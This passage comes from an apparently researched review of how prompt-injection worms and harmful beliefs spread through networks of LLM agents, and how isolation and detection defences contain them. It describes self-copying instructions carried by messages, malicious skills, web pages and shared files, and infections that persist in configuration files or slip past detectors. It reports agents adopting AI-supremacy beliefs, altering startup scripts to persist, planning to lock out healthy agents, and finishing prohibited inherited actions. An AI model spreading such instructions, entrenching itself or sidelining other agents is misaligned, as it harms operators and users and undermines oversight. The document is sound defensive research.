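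Files can therefore keep spreading the infection even if every infected agent is isolated instantly. Suppose ten agents are infected and have written 30 files that nobody has read yet, and the operator isolates all ten at once. If each file infects two agents on average (m = 2), the files will still infect 60 more. If the operator then isolates each new agent early enough to hold R at 0.7, each of the 60 starts a chain that averages 3.3 infections, including its own, for a total of about 200. Deleting the 30 files when the first ten agents were isolated would have prevented all of these infections.

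An outbreak can also seem over when it isn't. Benson, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *When and why direct transmission models can be used*, simulated a disease that spread among 2,000 hosts only through pathogen in the environment. No host was infected for about 45 hours, and then the outbreak restarted from pathogen that earlier hosts had left behind. A model that contains only hosts can't reproduce this, because its outbreak ends once no host is infected.

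Benson and colleagues found that a model doesn't need to track the environment separately if the pathogen survives there only briefly compared with the time a host stays infected. Adding the environmental route to the direct transmission rate then gives almost the same results. They tested this on a disease of farmed shrimp. When farmers tried to remove sick shrimp every 24 hours, the simpler model closely matched the full one. When they tried every six hours, the simpler model predicted slightly larger outbreaks that ended sooner.

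For agents, this suggests that whether a model can leave out files depends partly on how quickly the operator responds. A temporary file that disappears within minutes matters little if each agent stays infected for a day. It matters much more if the operator isolates agents within seconds, because files may then cause most of the remaining spread.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* provides some evidence from language models. The researchers simulated groups of 30 assistants that could affect one another only through files, so r was zero. They ran each of four AI models in three such groups, for up to 60 time steps. In one run, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. In another, a chain of infections stalled for 23 steps, then reached five more assistants because its files were still in circulation.

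A contaminated file can also infect other agents after one agent has resisted it. In one run, the first assistant to receive such a file never adopted its instruction, but the file later reached three others that did. Those three and the assistants infected after them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. The researchers infer that resetting assistants' memories won't end such an outbreak.

### A projection for 40,000 agents

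*AgentWorm* includes the largest projection of an outbreak considered here, covering 40,000 copies of OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs personal agents and connects them to messaging services. The researchers first measured how often their attack got one agent to store the harmful instruction, carry it out and pass it on. They then calculated how far the infection would spread if every agent contacted five others in each "interaction cycle".

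The projection uses an SIS model, short for susceptible, infected, susceptible, in which an agent that recovers can be infected again. Since agents in the tests never removed the instruction themselves, recovery happens only when someone cleans them. Let a be the attack's success rate, k the number of contacts per cycle, and g the share of infected agents cleaned per cycle. The infection then settles at a level where new infections balance cleaning:

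share infected = 1 − [−ln(1 − g)] / ln(1 + ka)

The logarithms convert changes per cycle into continuous rates. The researchers tried two values of g. Cleaning 5% of infected agents per cycle, which represents occasional manual checks, leaves 95–97% of all agents infected. Cleaning 50% still leaves 37–58% infected. They conclude that "cleanup frequency alone cannot prevent ecosystem-scale compromise".

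The equation does not support a conclusion that strong. The infected share reaches zero when g equals ka/(1 + ka), and both tested values are below that point. The last column of the table gives the share that would have to be cleaned.

| AI model running the agents | Attack success rate | Infected with 5% cleaned per cycle | Infected with 50% cleaned per cycle | Cleaning needed per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
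| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 97% | 58% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 97% | 56% | 80% |
| GLM-5, Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 96% | 48% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 95% | 37% | 67% |

The researchers also found that cleaning 50% of infected agents ends the outbreak when agents have one contact per cycle instead of five. With five contacts, cleaning more often would also help. Cleaning half of the infected agents three times per cycle removes 87.5% of them, which is enough for every model in the table.

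These thresholds assume that after one infected agent becomes 1 + ka infected agents over a cycle, cleaning removes the same share of all of them, including those infected moments earlier. If cleaning reaches only agents infected in previous cycles, the outbreak grows even if the operator cleans every one of them, because each will already have infected another 2 to 4.2 agents. In that case the researchers' conclusion is correct.

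So the operator has to clean agents within the cycle in which they were infected. The average infection has to last less than 0.6 of a cycle for Minimax agents and less than 0.9 for Kimi agents. This is the 1/b limit from the worm models in different units. The projection doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts, so it's hard to judge whether cleaning agents this quickly is practical. For Minimax agents, the limit would be about 14 hours if an agent takes a day to contact five others, but 36 seconds if it takes a minute.

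The figure of five contacts is also an assumption. Halving it lowers the cleaning needed for Minimax agents from 81% to 68%. The researchers expect real outbreaks to spread more slowly than in their tests, because agents will also have other messages to attend to and people may notice strange requests.

However, the projection leaves out files. Two of the three attack methods spread through a web page or a skill in a public marketplace, and both remain available after an operator cleans the agents. Suppose a malicious skill infects 1% of clean Minimax agents per cycle, in addition to infections from other agents. Cleaning 90% of infected agents per cycle would end the outbreak without the skill, but with it, the infection persists in about 1.5% of agents, or roughly 580 out of 40,000, for as long as the skill is available. Cleaning keeps the outbreak small, but ending it requires removing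 the skill.

The researchers recommend running agents in a sandbox that discards any change to their configuration files. In the equation, this lowers the attack's success rate rather than raising the cleaning rate, because an agent that can't store the instruction never becomes infected as the projection defines it.

### Mutation, contagion and recovery

The projection starts with an infection that an attacker has planted. The model in Wu and colleagues also covers outbreaks that start by accidental mutation, without an attacker. If each of M independent decisions has a small probability p of producing an unsafe strategy, the chance of at least one is:

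1 − (1 − p)^M

Suppose p is one in 100,000, and 1,000 agents each make 100 decisions a day. The chance that at least one unsafe strategy appears on a given day is 63%, and the average is one a day. Wu and colleagues note that failures may come in clusters instead, because agents share prompts and model versions.

Isolation can end each outbreak, but mutation keeps starting new ones. If R is 0.7 and one new unsafe strategy appears each day, every outbreak dies out after an average of 3.3 infections, but the operator has to contain another the next day. Making mutations rarer reduces the number of outbreaks but not their average size.

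To handle a network with several types of agent, Wu and colleagues combine contagion and recovery in a matrix like those in the network models. The average number of type b agents that one infected agent of type a will infect is:

K = λq / γ

Here λ is the rate at which the infected agent passes content to agents of type b, q is the probability that they adopt it, and γ is the rate at which type a agents recover. The spectral radius again gives R.

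A made-up example shows why the types matter. Suppose cautious agents adopt unsafe content 10% of the time and compliant agents 60% of the time. An infected cautious agent reaches one cautious agent and two compliant ones before it recovers, and an infected compliant agent reaches two cautious agents and one compliant one.

| Average number infected | By a cautious agent | By a compliant agent |
|---|---|---|
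| Cautious agents | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Compliant agents | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The spectral radius is 0.9, so outbreaks die out, even though an infected cautious agent infects 1.3 others on average. Most of those are compliant agents, which infect only 0.8 others each on average. Wu and colleagues' formula gives an expected outbreak size of about 13 infections if the first infected agent is cautious and 9 if it is compliant.

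If each compliant agent reaches one more compliant agent, R rises to 1.39 and outbreaks can grow. If each cautious agent reaches one more cautious agent instead, R rises only to 0.93. With R at 1.39, isolating compliant agents twice as fast lowers it to 0.78, while isolating cautious agents twice as fast lowers it only to 1.30. An operator with limited time should therefore isolate compliant agents first.

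Wu and colleagues count quarantine, resets and self-correction by an agent as recovery. Each increases γ for a type of agent, which lowers every matrix entry for that type. This assumes that an agent causes no further infections once it has recovered. Wu and colleagues recognise that stored files can connect agents that never run at the same time, but their matrix has no separate entries for files. Adding these entries would account for infections that continue after quarantine, as the term wm does in the simpler model.

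Most quantities in the model have no measured values yet. Wu and colleagues say that measuring contact and recovery rates requires experiments, with detailed logging, on groups of agents as they run. Their tests also provide little evidence about how often mutations happen. One type of agent did nothing harmful in 20 ordinary tasks, but they calculate that its harm rate could still be up to about 14% per task.

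In the tests that came closest to measuring adoption, agents that inherited another agent's unfinished harmful work carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, depending on the AI model. If those figures were the values of q, an infected agent would need to reach only 1.1 to 2.5 others for R to exceed 1. But the tests involved a single handover, so they didn't measure whether the second agent would have passed the strategy on, which an outbreak requires.

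### How well epidemic curves fit agents

All of these models assume that infections spread among agents roughly as a disease does. Durupinar (2026) tested this in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, using simulated crowds in which a language model controlled each agent's emotions. The model received a description of what an agent's neighbours were doing, then chose that agent's emotions and actions. No rule passed emotions directly from one agent to another.

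In the main test, 24 agents headed out of a building to a safe area, and one of them was panicked at the start. Averaged over 20 runs, the share of alarmed agents rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds. It then fell as the crowd reached safety and settled at about 22%.

Durupinar fitted both the SIS model and the SIR model to this curve. In the SIR model, recovered agents are immune, which was a poor assumption because agents that had calmed down could become alarmed again when they noticed panicked neighbours. The SIR model had a typical error of 12.8 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the SIS model. It could match the lasting alarm only if agents hardly ever recovered, which produced an R of 5.0. Fitting the SIS model to each run separately gave a median R of 1.4.

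An operator would need isolation to prevent 29% of transmission if R is 1.4, but 80% if it is 5.0. An estimate of R taken from the course of an outbreak depends heavily on whether agents can be reinfected.

Neither model fitted both the sharp rise and the later plateau. With fixed rates, an SIS curve that starts low climbs to its plateau and stays there, so it can't peak at 47% and then fall to 22%. Conditions probably changed when the agents reached safety. An operator's response would also change the rates partway through an outbreak, so a curve fitted to the first few minutes may not predict the rest well.

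Runs also varied widely around the average, with the share of agents alarmed at the end ranging from zero to 76%. An agent's position affected its chance of becoming alarmed, which a model that assumes uniform mixing would not capture. In a separate test, agents stood in a long, narrow lane with the panic starting at one end. Of those within 12 metres of the source, 97% became alarmed at some point, compared with 15% of those farthest away.

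One result does support the simple models. To test whether alarm needs a critical mass to spread, Durupinar let transmission rise faster than the number of alarmed agents. This didn't improve the fit, which suggests that a few infected agents can start an outbreak without a critical mass.

These results may not apply closely to harmful instructions. Each agent's memory held only its six most recent events, covering about 15 to 20 seconds, so alarm could fade quickly. An instruction stored in a configuration file doesn't fade this way, so agents that have one would probably recover much less often.

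The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* are a closer match, and their infections didn't follow a standard epidemic curve either. Assistants infected early in a run each went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, which would normally make an outbreak accelerate. Instead, the number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. The researchers attribute this to the limited rate at which people exchanged files. An assistant that read a contaminated file adopted the instruction in 69–100% of cases, depending on the AI model, but only 18–55% of the files that clean assistants read were contaminated.

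The spread was also uneven. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. In smaller simulations with up to 12 assistants, the researchers tested whether measures of network structure, such as group size, number of connections and number of readers per file, could predict how far an infection would spread. Across the four AI models combined, each measure's correlation with the share infected was between −0.05 and 0.07. They concluded that the outcome depended more on which files the infection reached and how widely people shared them. To estimate w and m, an operator would therefore need records of which agents wrote and read each file, not just a map of the connections between agents.

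## Experiments on how agents infect one another

The epidemic models depend on how often an agent adopts harmful content it receives and how often it then passes that content on. Researchers have measured these rates in experiments with real language models, first in simple set-ups and then, in 2026, with agents that keep memories and use tools.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* and Wu and colleagues describe three early demonstrations. In Prompt Infection (2024), text copied itself from one agent to the next in conversation. In Agent Smith (2024), an image spread between simulated agents as they met in pairs. Morris II, a worm, targeted email assistants that store incoming mail and retrieve it when writing new messages, so one malicious email could end up in many outgoing ones. It gained no lasting control of the assistants, as *AgentWorm* points out, and stopped once they no longer retrieved the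 malicious email.

Researchers designed all three attacks to spread, but self-copying prompt injections can also emerge in training. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this had happened while it was training its own models against attacks. The injections copied themselves into emails, files and chains of Slack messages, although OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. This suggests that blocking only an agent's chat messages would leave email and files open as routes, though the finding concerns spread rather than isolation.

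The four sets of 2026 experiments below also measured spread. None isolated an agent during an outbreak, so they provide only indirect evidence about isolation, based on where the infection was stored, when it moved and which agents passed it on.

### Messages and configuration files

*AgentWorm* tested OpenClaw agents that had separate files and could reach one another only through a simulated messaging channel. In each trial, the researchers infected one agent and left it to infect a second without further help. The first agent had up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight conversation turns. A trial succeeded only if the second agent wrote the harmful instruction into its configuration file, carried it out after a restart, and passed it on when given an ordinary request.

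The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of five AI models, three harmful actions and three routes of infection, 2,250 in all. The attack succeeded in 63% of them. An infected agent succeeded in 82% of trials when it recommended a malicious skill, 55% when it sent the instruction directly and 51% when it shared a web page containing the instruction. Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant model, but the malicious skill still worked on its agents in 53% of trials, compared with 31% for direct messages.

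Direct messages infected GLM-5 in 62% of trials when the harmful action was to collect information about the computer, but in 16% when it was to fetch further commands from the attacker. These results don't fit the researchers' conclusion that success depended entirely on the route and not on the harmful action. An operator therefore can't assume one infection rate applies to every kind of harmful content.

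Repeated attempts also made agents much more likely to give in. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave in on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%. For Kimi-K2.5, the rate rose from 22% to 40%. Isolating an infected agent can therefore protect other agents that have already resisted it once, by preventing further attempts.

In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times. In every trial, the instruction was still in the agent's configuration file after the fifth restart. On average, agents carried it out after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. A reset that clears only the context would therefore leave this infection in place.

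Another test followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops, where a hop is one agent infecting another. Chains averaged 4.8 hops with the malicious skill, 4.1 with the web page and 3.0 with direct messages. Direct messages grew vaguer as each agent rewrote them, while the skill and the web page stayed the same however many agents shared them. Many of the skill chains reached the five-hop limit and might have continued. If an operator first notices the last agent in such a chain, isolating it leaves every earlier agent infected and the skill still available.

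The skill attack also works outside OpenClaw. When the researchers adapted it to Hermes Agent, a program developed by a different organisation, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the same AI model in OpenClaw. Hermes Agent scans new skills and loads their full contents only when needed, which made the attack harder but didn't prevent it.

### Agents that spread an infection without showing it

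Some agents passed the instruction on without carrying out the harmful action. Kimi-K2.5 agents often stored the instruction but refused to run the command. They passed it on in 55% of trials but completed all three stages in only 40%. So in about 15% of trials, an agent spread the infection without performing the action an operator would be most likely to notice.

Restricting the commands that agents can run makes every infected agent behave this way. The researchers tested this restriction and a sandbox, both built into OpenClaw, on four of the AI models. They ran 180 trials with each control and took the rates without controls from the main experiment.

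| Stage of infection | No control | Restricted commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stores the instruction in its configuration | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent carries out the harmful action after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passes the instruction on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Both controls reduced the overall success rate to zero, because success required all three stages. But restricting commands barely affected the spread. An operator relying on this control would see no harmful actions and might conclude that the outbreak was over. A detector that looks for harmful actions would also miss the infected agents, so the operator wouldn't know which ones to isolate.

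The sandbox worked because it discards any change to the configuration file when a session ends. The researchers tested whether agents passed the instruction on in a fresh channel, so an agent might still forward a message it has just received and infect others during the session in which it was attacked.

Both controls were in place before the attack, so these trials show how to prevent infections, not how to contain an outbreak. Turning on the sandbox later would presumably not remove any instruction already in the original configuration file. Few users seem to have either control. Of the 82 readable configuration files that the researchers collected from public repositories, three restricted commands and none enabled the sandbox.

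### Beliefs that spread through a team

The infections in *AgentWorm* were instructions to run particular commands. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could also persuade one another to adopt beliefs and goals.

The experiments used teams of six agents that worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent on each team started with a belief and the aim of spreading it, and could only send direct messages. The beliefs ranged from concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over people. Another agent counted as infected if, at the end, the notes in its memory clearly advocated the belief.

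Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs generally spread more easily, and Haiku agents did adopt those.

How far the belief spread also depended on which agents could message each other. In one layout, the first infected agent could message all of the other five agents. In the other, it could message only one, which could message the remaining four. Far fewer agents adopted the belief in the second layout, because the middle agent usually failed to pass it on.

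This is some of the better evidence for isolating a single agent. Much of the spread in these teams came directly from the first infected agent, so isolating it early would probably have prevented many infections. But the second layout limited that agent's contacts from the start, which differs from cutting its links after it has begun to infect others.

Isolating an infected agent late would have left much more of the infection behind. Infected Gemini agents wrote the belief into shared files and sometimes changed a startup script so that the belief would persist. Agents that had started out healthy also discussed converting or removing agents that hadn't joined them. In one case, they labelled another agent hostile and planned to lock it out of the code. An operator who relied on the agents' reports could isolate a healthy agent by mistake.

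Papadopoulos and colleagues also had agents meet in pairs and cleared their contexts between meetings, so an infection could survive only in an agent's files. This time, most tests used instructions to carry out an action, such as installing software from an unknown source. These instructions spread at a fairly steady rate from one generation of agents to the next.

Infected agents spread the instruction much more often when they had stored it in a file that the harness loads into their instructions at the start of every session. They had done this in 88% of later meetings, and they infected the next agent in 55% of those. Agents that had used other files succeeded only 17% of the time, mainly because they often didn't try to spread the instruction. An operator who can't clean everything at once should therefore start with the files that agents load automatically.

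At a 55% success rate, an infected agent that meets two healthy ones will infect 1.1 of them on average, which is enough for an outbreak to grow. To bring that average below 1 in this set-up, an operator would usually have to isolate each infected agent before its second meeting.

Beliefs were less stable than instructions to act. In some chains, the share of agents infected held steady while the original belief faded, because each agent restated it in its own words. For example, a message about AI rights turned into a general promise to treat other minds as real. Such rewording would be hard for a filter to catch, as agent A's note would have been.

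The researchers expect, though they didn't test it, that once much of a network is infected, an operator would have to reset most of the infected agents at once, since any left infected could reinfect the others.

### Why a short warning worked in one study but not another

Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to some agents' instructions warning them about ideas that promote their own spread. In the paired meetings, this stopped the harmful instructions from spreading. The researchers then tried more than 150 new versions of the harmful instructions on agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, looking for ones that could overcome the warning, and none spread beyond one agent. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean its own file.

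Warnings were much less effective in *AgentWorm*. The researchers tested three kinds, all based on advice that OpenClaw users share with one another.

| Warning in the agent's instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Be careful with outside actions and links | 55% |
| Also treat outside content as data, not instructions | 53% |
| Also refuse requests to change configuration files | 37% |

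One possible reason for the difference is that the warnings covered different things. The warning in *Mind Viruses* described requests to pass something on, which all the successful infections contained. The warnings in *AgentWorm* mostly concerned untrusted content, and agents may not have regarded a colleague or an installed skill as untrusted.

The location of the harmful instruction probably mattered too. In *AgentWorm*, it often ended up in the same file as the warning. Agents then gave the two equal authority and tended to follow the more specific one, which was usually the harmful instruction. The studies also used different AI models and attacks, so the results aren't directly comparable.

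An operator who isolates the infected agents could also quickly warn the healthy ones. However, neither study introduced a warning after an outbreak had started, so its value at that point is unknown. A warning about self-spreading ideas would also probably do little to stop an honest factual error, which agents repeat without being asked.

### Documents that people share

The main experiment in *Share-Borne AI Virus* used 36 small settings, such as a hospital department or a group of friends planning an event. Each setting had 3 to 12 people with their own assistants and lasted 10 to 20 time steps. The assistants could affect one another only through files, and one document contained the attack at the start. The researchers ran every setting twice with each of four AI models.

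| AI model | Assistants that adopted the harmful goal | Runs that reached at least two hops | Runs that reached at least four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

The last column understates how far infections could travel, because many runs ended while a chain was still growing. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that a chain has a 71% chance of continuing at each hop with GPT-5.6 Luna and a 98% chance with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At these rates, about half of the remaining Luna chains would end every two hops, while most DeepSeek chains would continue for as long as there were assistants to infect.

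Some assistants adopted the harmful goal but lost the instruction to pass it on. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants adopted the goal, but only 71% kept enough of the instruction to spread it. Isolating assistants that have the goal but cannot spread it might prevent harmful actions, but it would not slow the outbreak.

None of the models showed measurable recovery without intervention. Assistants that had stored the goal and the instruction still had them in nearly every case up to 15 steps later.

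Without the outside service that restores the attack text in each document, the infection was much weaker. In a separate test using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reached 21% of assistants in a form that could spread, and it made a second hop in only 30% of runs. Infected assistants left the harmful text out of about a third of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about two-thirds at later hops.

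Blocking the outside service for every assistant might therefore slow an outbreak more than isolating any one of them. It might not stop the outbreak, since some infections still spread without the service. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different AI models and the researchers put less effort into developing the second attack.

The attack was harder to develop against more resistant models. Finding a version that spread took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped their search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second hop. They regard this as evidence that resistance makes an attack more expensive, but not that Grok 4.6 is immune.

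### How much time isolation would have had

The three larger settings, which each had 30 assistants and started with three contaminated documents, provide better evidence on timing. The infection reached 60–80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% with Kimi-K2.6, and 90–100% with the other two models.

The R of 1.66 used in earlier calculations comes from these runs. It is an average over only 103 assistants infected in the first 15 steps, including one that infected 19 others. Without that assistant, R would be about 1.5, so the outbreaks would still have grown.

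Even without any intervention, assistants infected between steps 16 and 30 infected fewer than one other on average, because fewer healthy assistants remained. An operator who isolated an assistant at that stage might see the outbreak slow and wrongly conclude that isolation had slowed it.

The median generation interval was 10 steps, and the middle half of intervals fell between 7 and 16. The interval mostly reflects how often people gave their assistants work. If an operator isolated every infected assistant 10 steps after its infection and withdrew all the files it had written, this would prevent about half of transmission, more than the 40% needed to make the outbreak shrink.

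Isolating an assistant without withdrawing its files would prevent fewer infections. The median time between an assistant writing an infected file and someone else's assistant catching the infection from it was three steps. An assistant isolated at step 10 may already have written the file that infects another at step 12. The operator would need to isolate assistants sooner, or also find and withdraw their files.

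### Why most infected assistants infected nobody

Of the 318 assistants infected in the 12 larger runs, 53% infected no others, while the most infectious fifth caused 69% of all transmissions. Some of this unevenness was unavoidable. The runs counted only each assistant's first infection, and some of those came from the original documents, so the average infected assistant had to cause fewer than one infection over a whole run. Assistants infected late also had little time to infect others. But among those infected in the first 30 steps, 43% still infected no others and the top fifth caused 62% of transmissions.

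The remaining difference came largely from how many other assistants read an assistant's files. The three most infectious assistants infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each had the most widely read files in its run. An assistant whose user never asked it to write anything for other people had no way to spread the infection.

Among assistants with at least five turns, those with many readers were about as likely to become infected (93%) as those with few (92%). Having many readers affected how far an assistant could spread the infection, but not whether it adopted the harmful goal after seeing it.

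Assistants also differed in how often they copied the harmful goal into their work. In the smaller settings, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro included it in 83–86% of the files they wrote after infection. GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 did so about half as often. In the larger settings, no Luna assistant infected more than three others.

An operator who isolates one infected assistant at random will therefore probably prevent no further infections, because most infected assistants would infect nobody. But isolating one of the few with many readers before it writes anything could prevent a large part of the outbreak. Records of who reads whose files could help identify these assistants in advance. Choosing targets this way would help less with Luna, where transmission was more even.

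### A file that kept infecting readers

The file that directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps came from a DeepSeek-V4-Pro run. An assistant infected near the start of the run wrote it at step 5. The file led to 22 of the run's 30 infections, either directly or through those 14 assistants.

Isolating or resetting the author at step 6 would have left the file in circulation, and the file could have reinfected a reset author. But the researchers didn't reset any assistants during these runs, so they didn't test their conclusion that resets can't end such an outbreak.

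Removing that one file at step 6 would probably have prevented many of the 22 infections, but perhaps not all, because some of those assistants could have read another infected file later.

It isn't always clear early on which document to remove. In 10 of the 12 larger runs, more than half of the infections traced back to a single one of the three original documents. But in one GPT-OSS-120B run, the leading source of infections changed three times. An operator who removed only the leading source early in that run would have left in place the document that ended up causing the most infections.

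The researchers suggest checking the most widely shared files first. They also tested a classifier that looks for suspicious instructions in assistants' memories. It flagged all 104 infected memories from the main attack and none of 104 ordinary ones. But it caught only one of five memories that contained a false belief but no instructions. The classifier checked saved memories after the runs had ended, so the test doesn't show how much it would slow an outbreak.

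### Work inherited from another agent

An agent can also pick up an unsafe strategy by taking over another agent's unfinished work. Wu and colleagues tested this with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 scenarios that include releasing software, issuing refunds and handling medical information. Each scenario gave the agent a safe way to finish the task and a prohibited one.

The researchers used an AI model with weakened safeguards to start each task in a harmful way. They stopped it just before it carried out the prohibited action, then gave the record to another agent, presented it as that agent's own earlier work, and told the agent only to continue. For comparison, they gave the same agents ordinary versions of the tasks and direct requests for the prohibited action. A protected log recorded what the agents actually did.

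| AI model | Harmful action on normal tasks | After a direct harmful request | After inheriting harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Agents that almost never misbehaved on normal tasks often did so when they inherited harmful work. Three of the four models took harmful actions much more often after inheriting such work than after a direct request. In a variant that presented the unfinished action as ordinary text, a model labelled GPT-5.5 carried out the harmful action in 53% of scenarios, compared with 21% after a direct request. Each figure comes from about 20 scenarios with one attempt each, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

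The researchers also tested which part of the record had the most influence by giving two of the models only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the harmful work. GLM-5.3-Flash then carried out the harmful action in 5–20% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in none. All six of GLM's harmful cases were among the 22 in which the shortened record ended with a complete action. In the other 38, the record broke off partway through the text.

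With the shortened records, DeepSeek-V4-Flash never completed a task safely. It either ran out of time or left the task unfinished, so the lower rates don't mean that the agents had recognised the problem. An operator who counts only harmful actions could mistake a stuck agent for a recovered one.

These tests didn't include quarantine, but they suggest a risk when an operator isolates an agent and has another finish its task. If the replacement receives the full record of the old agent's work, it may carry out the action that isolation was meant to stop. Starting again from the original request would avoid this. If the replacement needs some of the earlier work, removing actions the old agent had proposed but not yet taken could reduce the risk.

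## Tests of isolating agents and cutting their links

Researchers have built defences that automatically isolate agents while a team is still working. Most check what the agents write, flag suspicious agents and stop their messages from reaching the others. The tests mostly use small teams that discuss a question over a few rounds, with an attacker controlling some members from the start.

### How G-Safeguard finds and cuts off agents

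Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, describe an early defence of this kind. It represents the team as a graph, in which each agent is a node and each channel for sending messages is a link. After every round of discussion, it goes through four steps:

1. A text-embedding model turns everything an agent has said into a list of numbers, so that similar statements get similar numbers. It does the same for the messages on each link.
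2. A graph neural network updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that write to it and the messages they sent. The result reflects the agent's surroundings as well as its own words.
3. A classifier converts the result into a probability that the agent is compromised.
4. The defence deletes all outgoing links of the agents it flags before the next round starts.

A flagged agent can still receive messages, call tools and write to any shared stores, so this is a narrower measure than quarantine.

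Wang and colleagues trained the detector on simulated conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers. Some attackers were told to argue for a wrong answer. Others passed on a command hidden in a tool's output or repeated false information that the researchers had put in their memory. The tests covered five AI models and networks arranged as chains, trees, stars or at random.

The defence usually stopped the problem from growing. In star networks of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering commonsense questions, the share of agents in error rose from 25% to 74% over three rounds without the defence, but only from 25% to 29% with it. The average benefit on such questions was about 18 percentage points in chains and trees and 25 in the better-connected stars and random networks, where errors had more routes to spread. A detector trained on teams of eight also worked on much larger ones, reducing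 the share in error after three rounds from 51% to 12% in a team of 65.

The defence helped much less when many agents were compromised from the start. Under the tool attack, 43% of Llama 3.1 agents in a chain were already misbehaving in the first round. After three rounds, the share was 61% with the defence and 70% without it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same attack did more damage with the defence than without it in all four network shapes, possibly because the detector cut off healthy agents whose messages would have helped the others resist.

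These tests favour isolation because the defence acts early. The results with and without it already differ clearly in the first round after the opening answers, so the defence must have made its first cuts before most of the persuasion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the defence identifies an attacker, and that it can only limit further spread.

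### Separating the source from the agents it converted

G-Safeguard's training labels mark only the original attackers. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *INFA-GUARD* that a defence should also look for agents that behaved correctly at first and then changed after hearing from an attacker.

One experiment let attackers act for one round, then compared removing the threat from the attackers alone with also removing it from the agents they had converted. When the converted agents remained, the attack's success rate after three rounds was higher by 11% for memory attacks and 30% for tool attacks. This is fairly direct evidence that neutralising the source doesn't end an infection that has already reached other agents.

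The INFA-Guard defence gives each agent two scores, one for being an attacker and one for having been converted. To spot conversions, it compares an agent's latest reply with its previous one and with the average of its replies so far. It also uses the fact that an agent can be converted only by one it receives messages from. If a flagged agent has no suspicious neighbour, INFA-Guard clears it only if it is far from any known attacker and its conversion score isn't rising. Otherwise, INFA-Guard looks for the source among the agent's neighbours.

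This could help when the first detected agent isn't the source, because detecting one infected agent triggers a check of those around it. But it assumes that infections travel only by message. In the earlier example, agent B caught the problem from a note in a shared folder, and neither defence includes shared folders in its graph. INFA-Guard might therefore classify B as healthy, or flag a healthy agent that exchanges messages with B.

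INFA-Guard also responds differently, by replacing each attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least suspicious and using a separate model, GPT-4o, to rewrite the replies of converted agents. It leaves all the links in place. The table shows the share of agents in error after three rounds, in random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents. AgentXposed, another defence, questions agents to uncover bad intentions.

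| Defence | Commonsense questions | General knowledge questions | Maths problems | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 41% | 18% | 68% | 38% |
| G-Safeguard | 32% | 18% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| INFA-Guard | 23% | 15% | 7% | 2% | 6% |
| AgentXposed, removing agents | 49% | 41% | 36% | 50% | 25% |
| AgentXposed, redirecting agents | 55% | 42% | 27% | 49% | 27% |

INFA-Guard also matched or beat G-Safeguard on all five tests when the agents ran on Qwen3-235B. But AgentSafe, which checks identities and restricts who can see which data, did better against the tool attack on Qwen agents, leaving 0.3% of agents in error compared with INFA-Guard's 3.7%.

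### Removing agents or correcting them

The two versions of AgentXposed, one that removes agents and one that corrects them, give the cleanest comparison of the two approaches because they use the same detection method. Removal did better than correction on commonsense questions but worse on maths, where both versions left more agents in error than having no defence. Finding the right agents probably mattered more than whether the defence removed or corrected them.

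INFA-Guard's results are more favourable to correction. Under the tool attack on GPT-4o-mini agents, the share of agents in error fell from 6% after one round to 2% after three with INFA-Guard, but rose from 9% to 13% with G-Safeguard. Zhou and colleagues found that removing INFA-Guard's replacement and rewriting step weakened it more than removing any other component. They attribute this to the advantage of keeping the network whole over cutting links.

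Some of the improvement may have come from using a stronger model. GPT-4o rewrote the converted agents' replies, and its instructions were to give the correct answer as well as remove harmful content. In a team of GPT-4o-mini agents, it was therefore answering some of the questions itself. This is less likely to explain the gains with Qwen3-235B, which is much more capable than GPT-4o-mini.

Correcting a reply also leaves the agent's own files unchanged. The correction may be enough in a short discussion, where an agent that has been persuaded can change its mind again after hearing better arguments. It would do little about an instruction stored in a configuration file.

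### How much happens before the first cut

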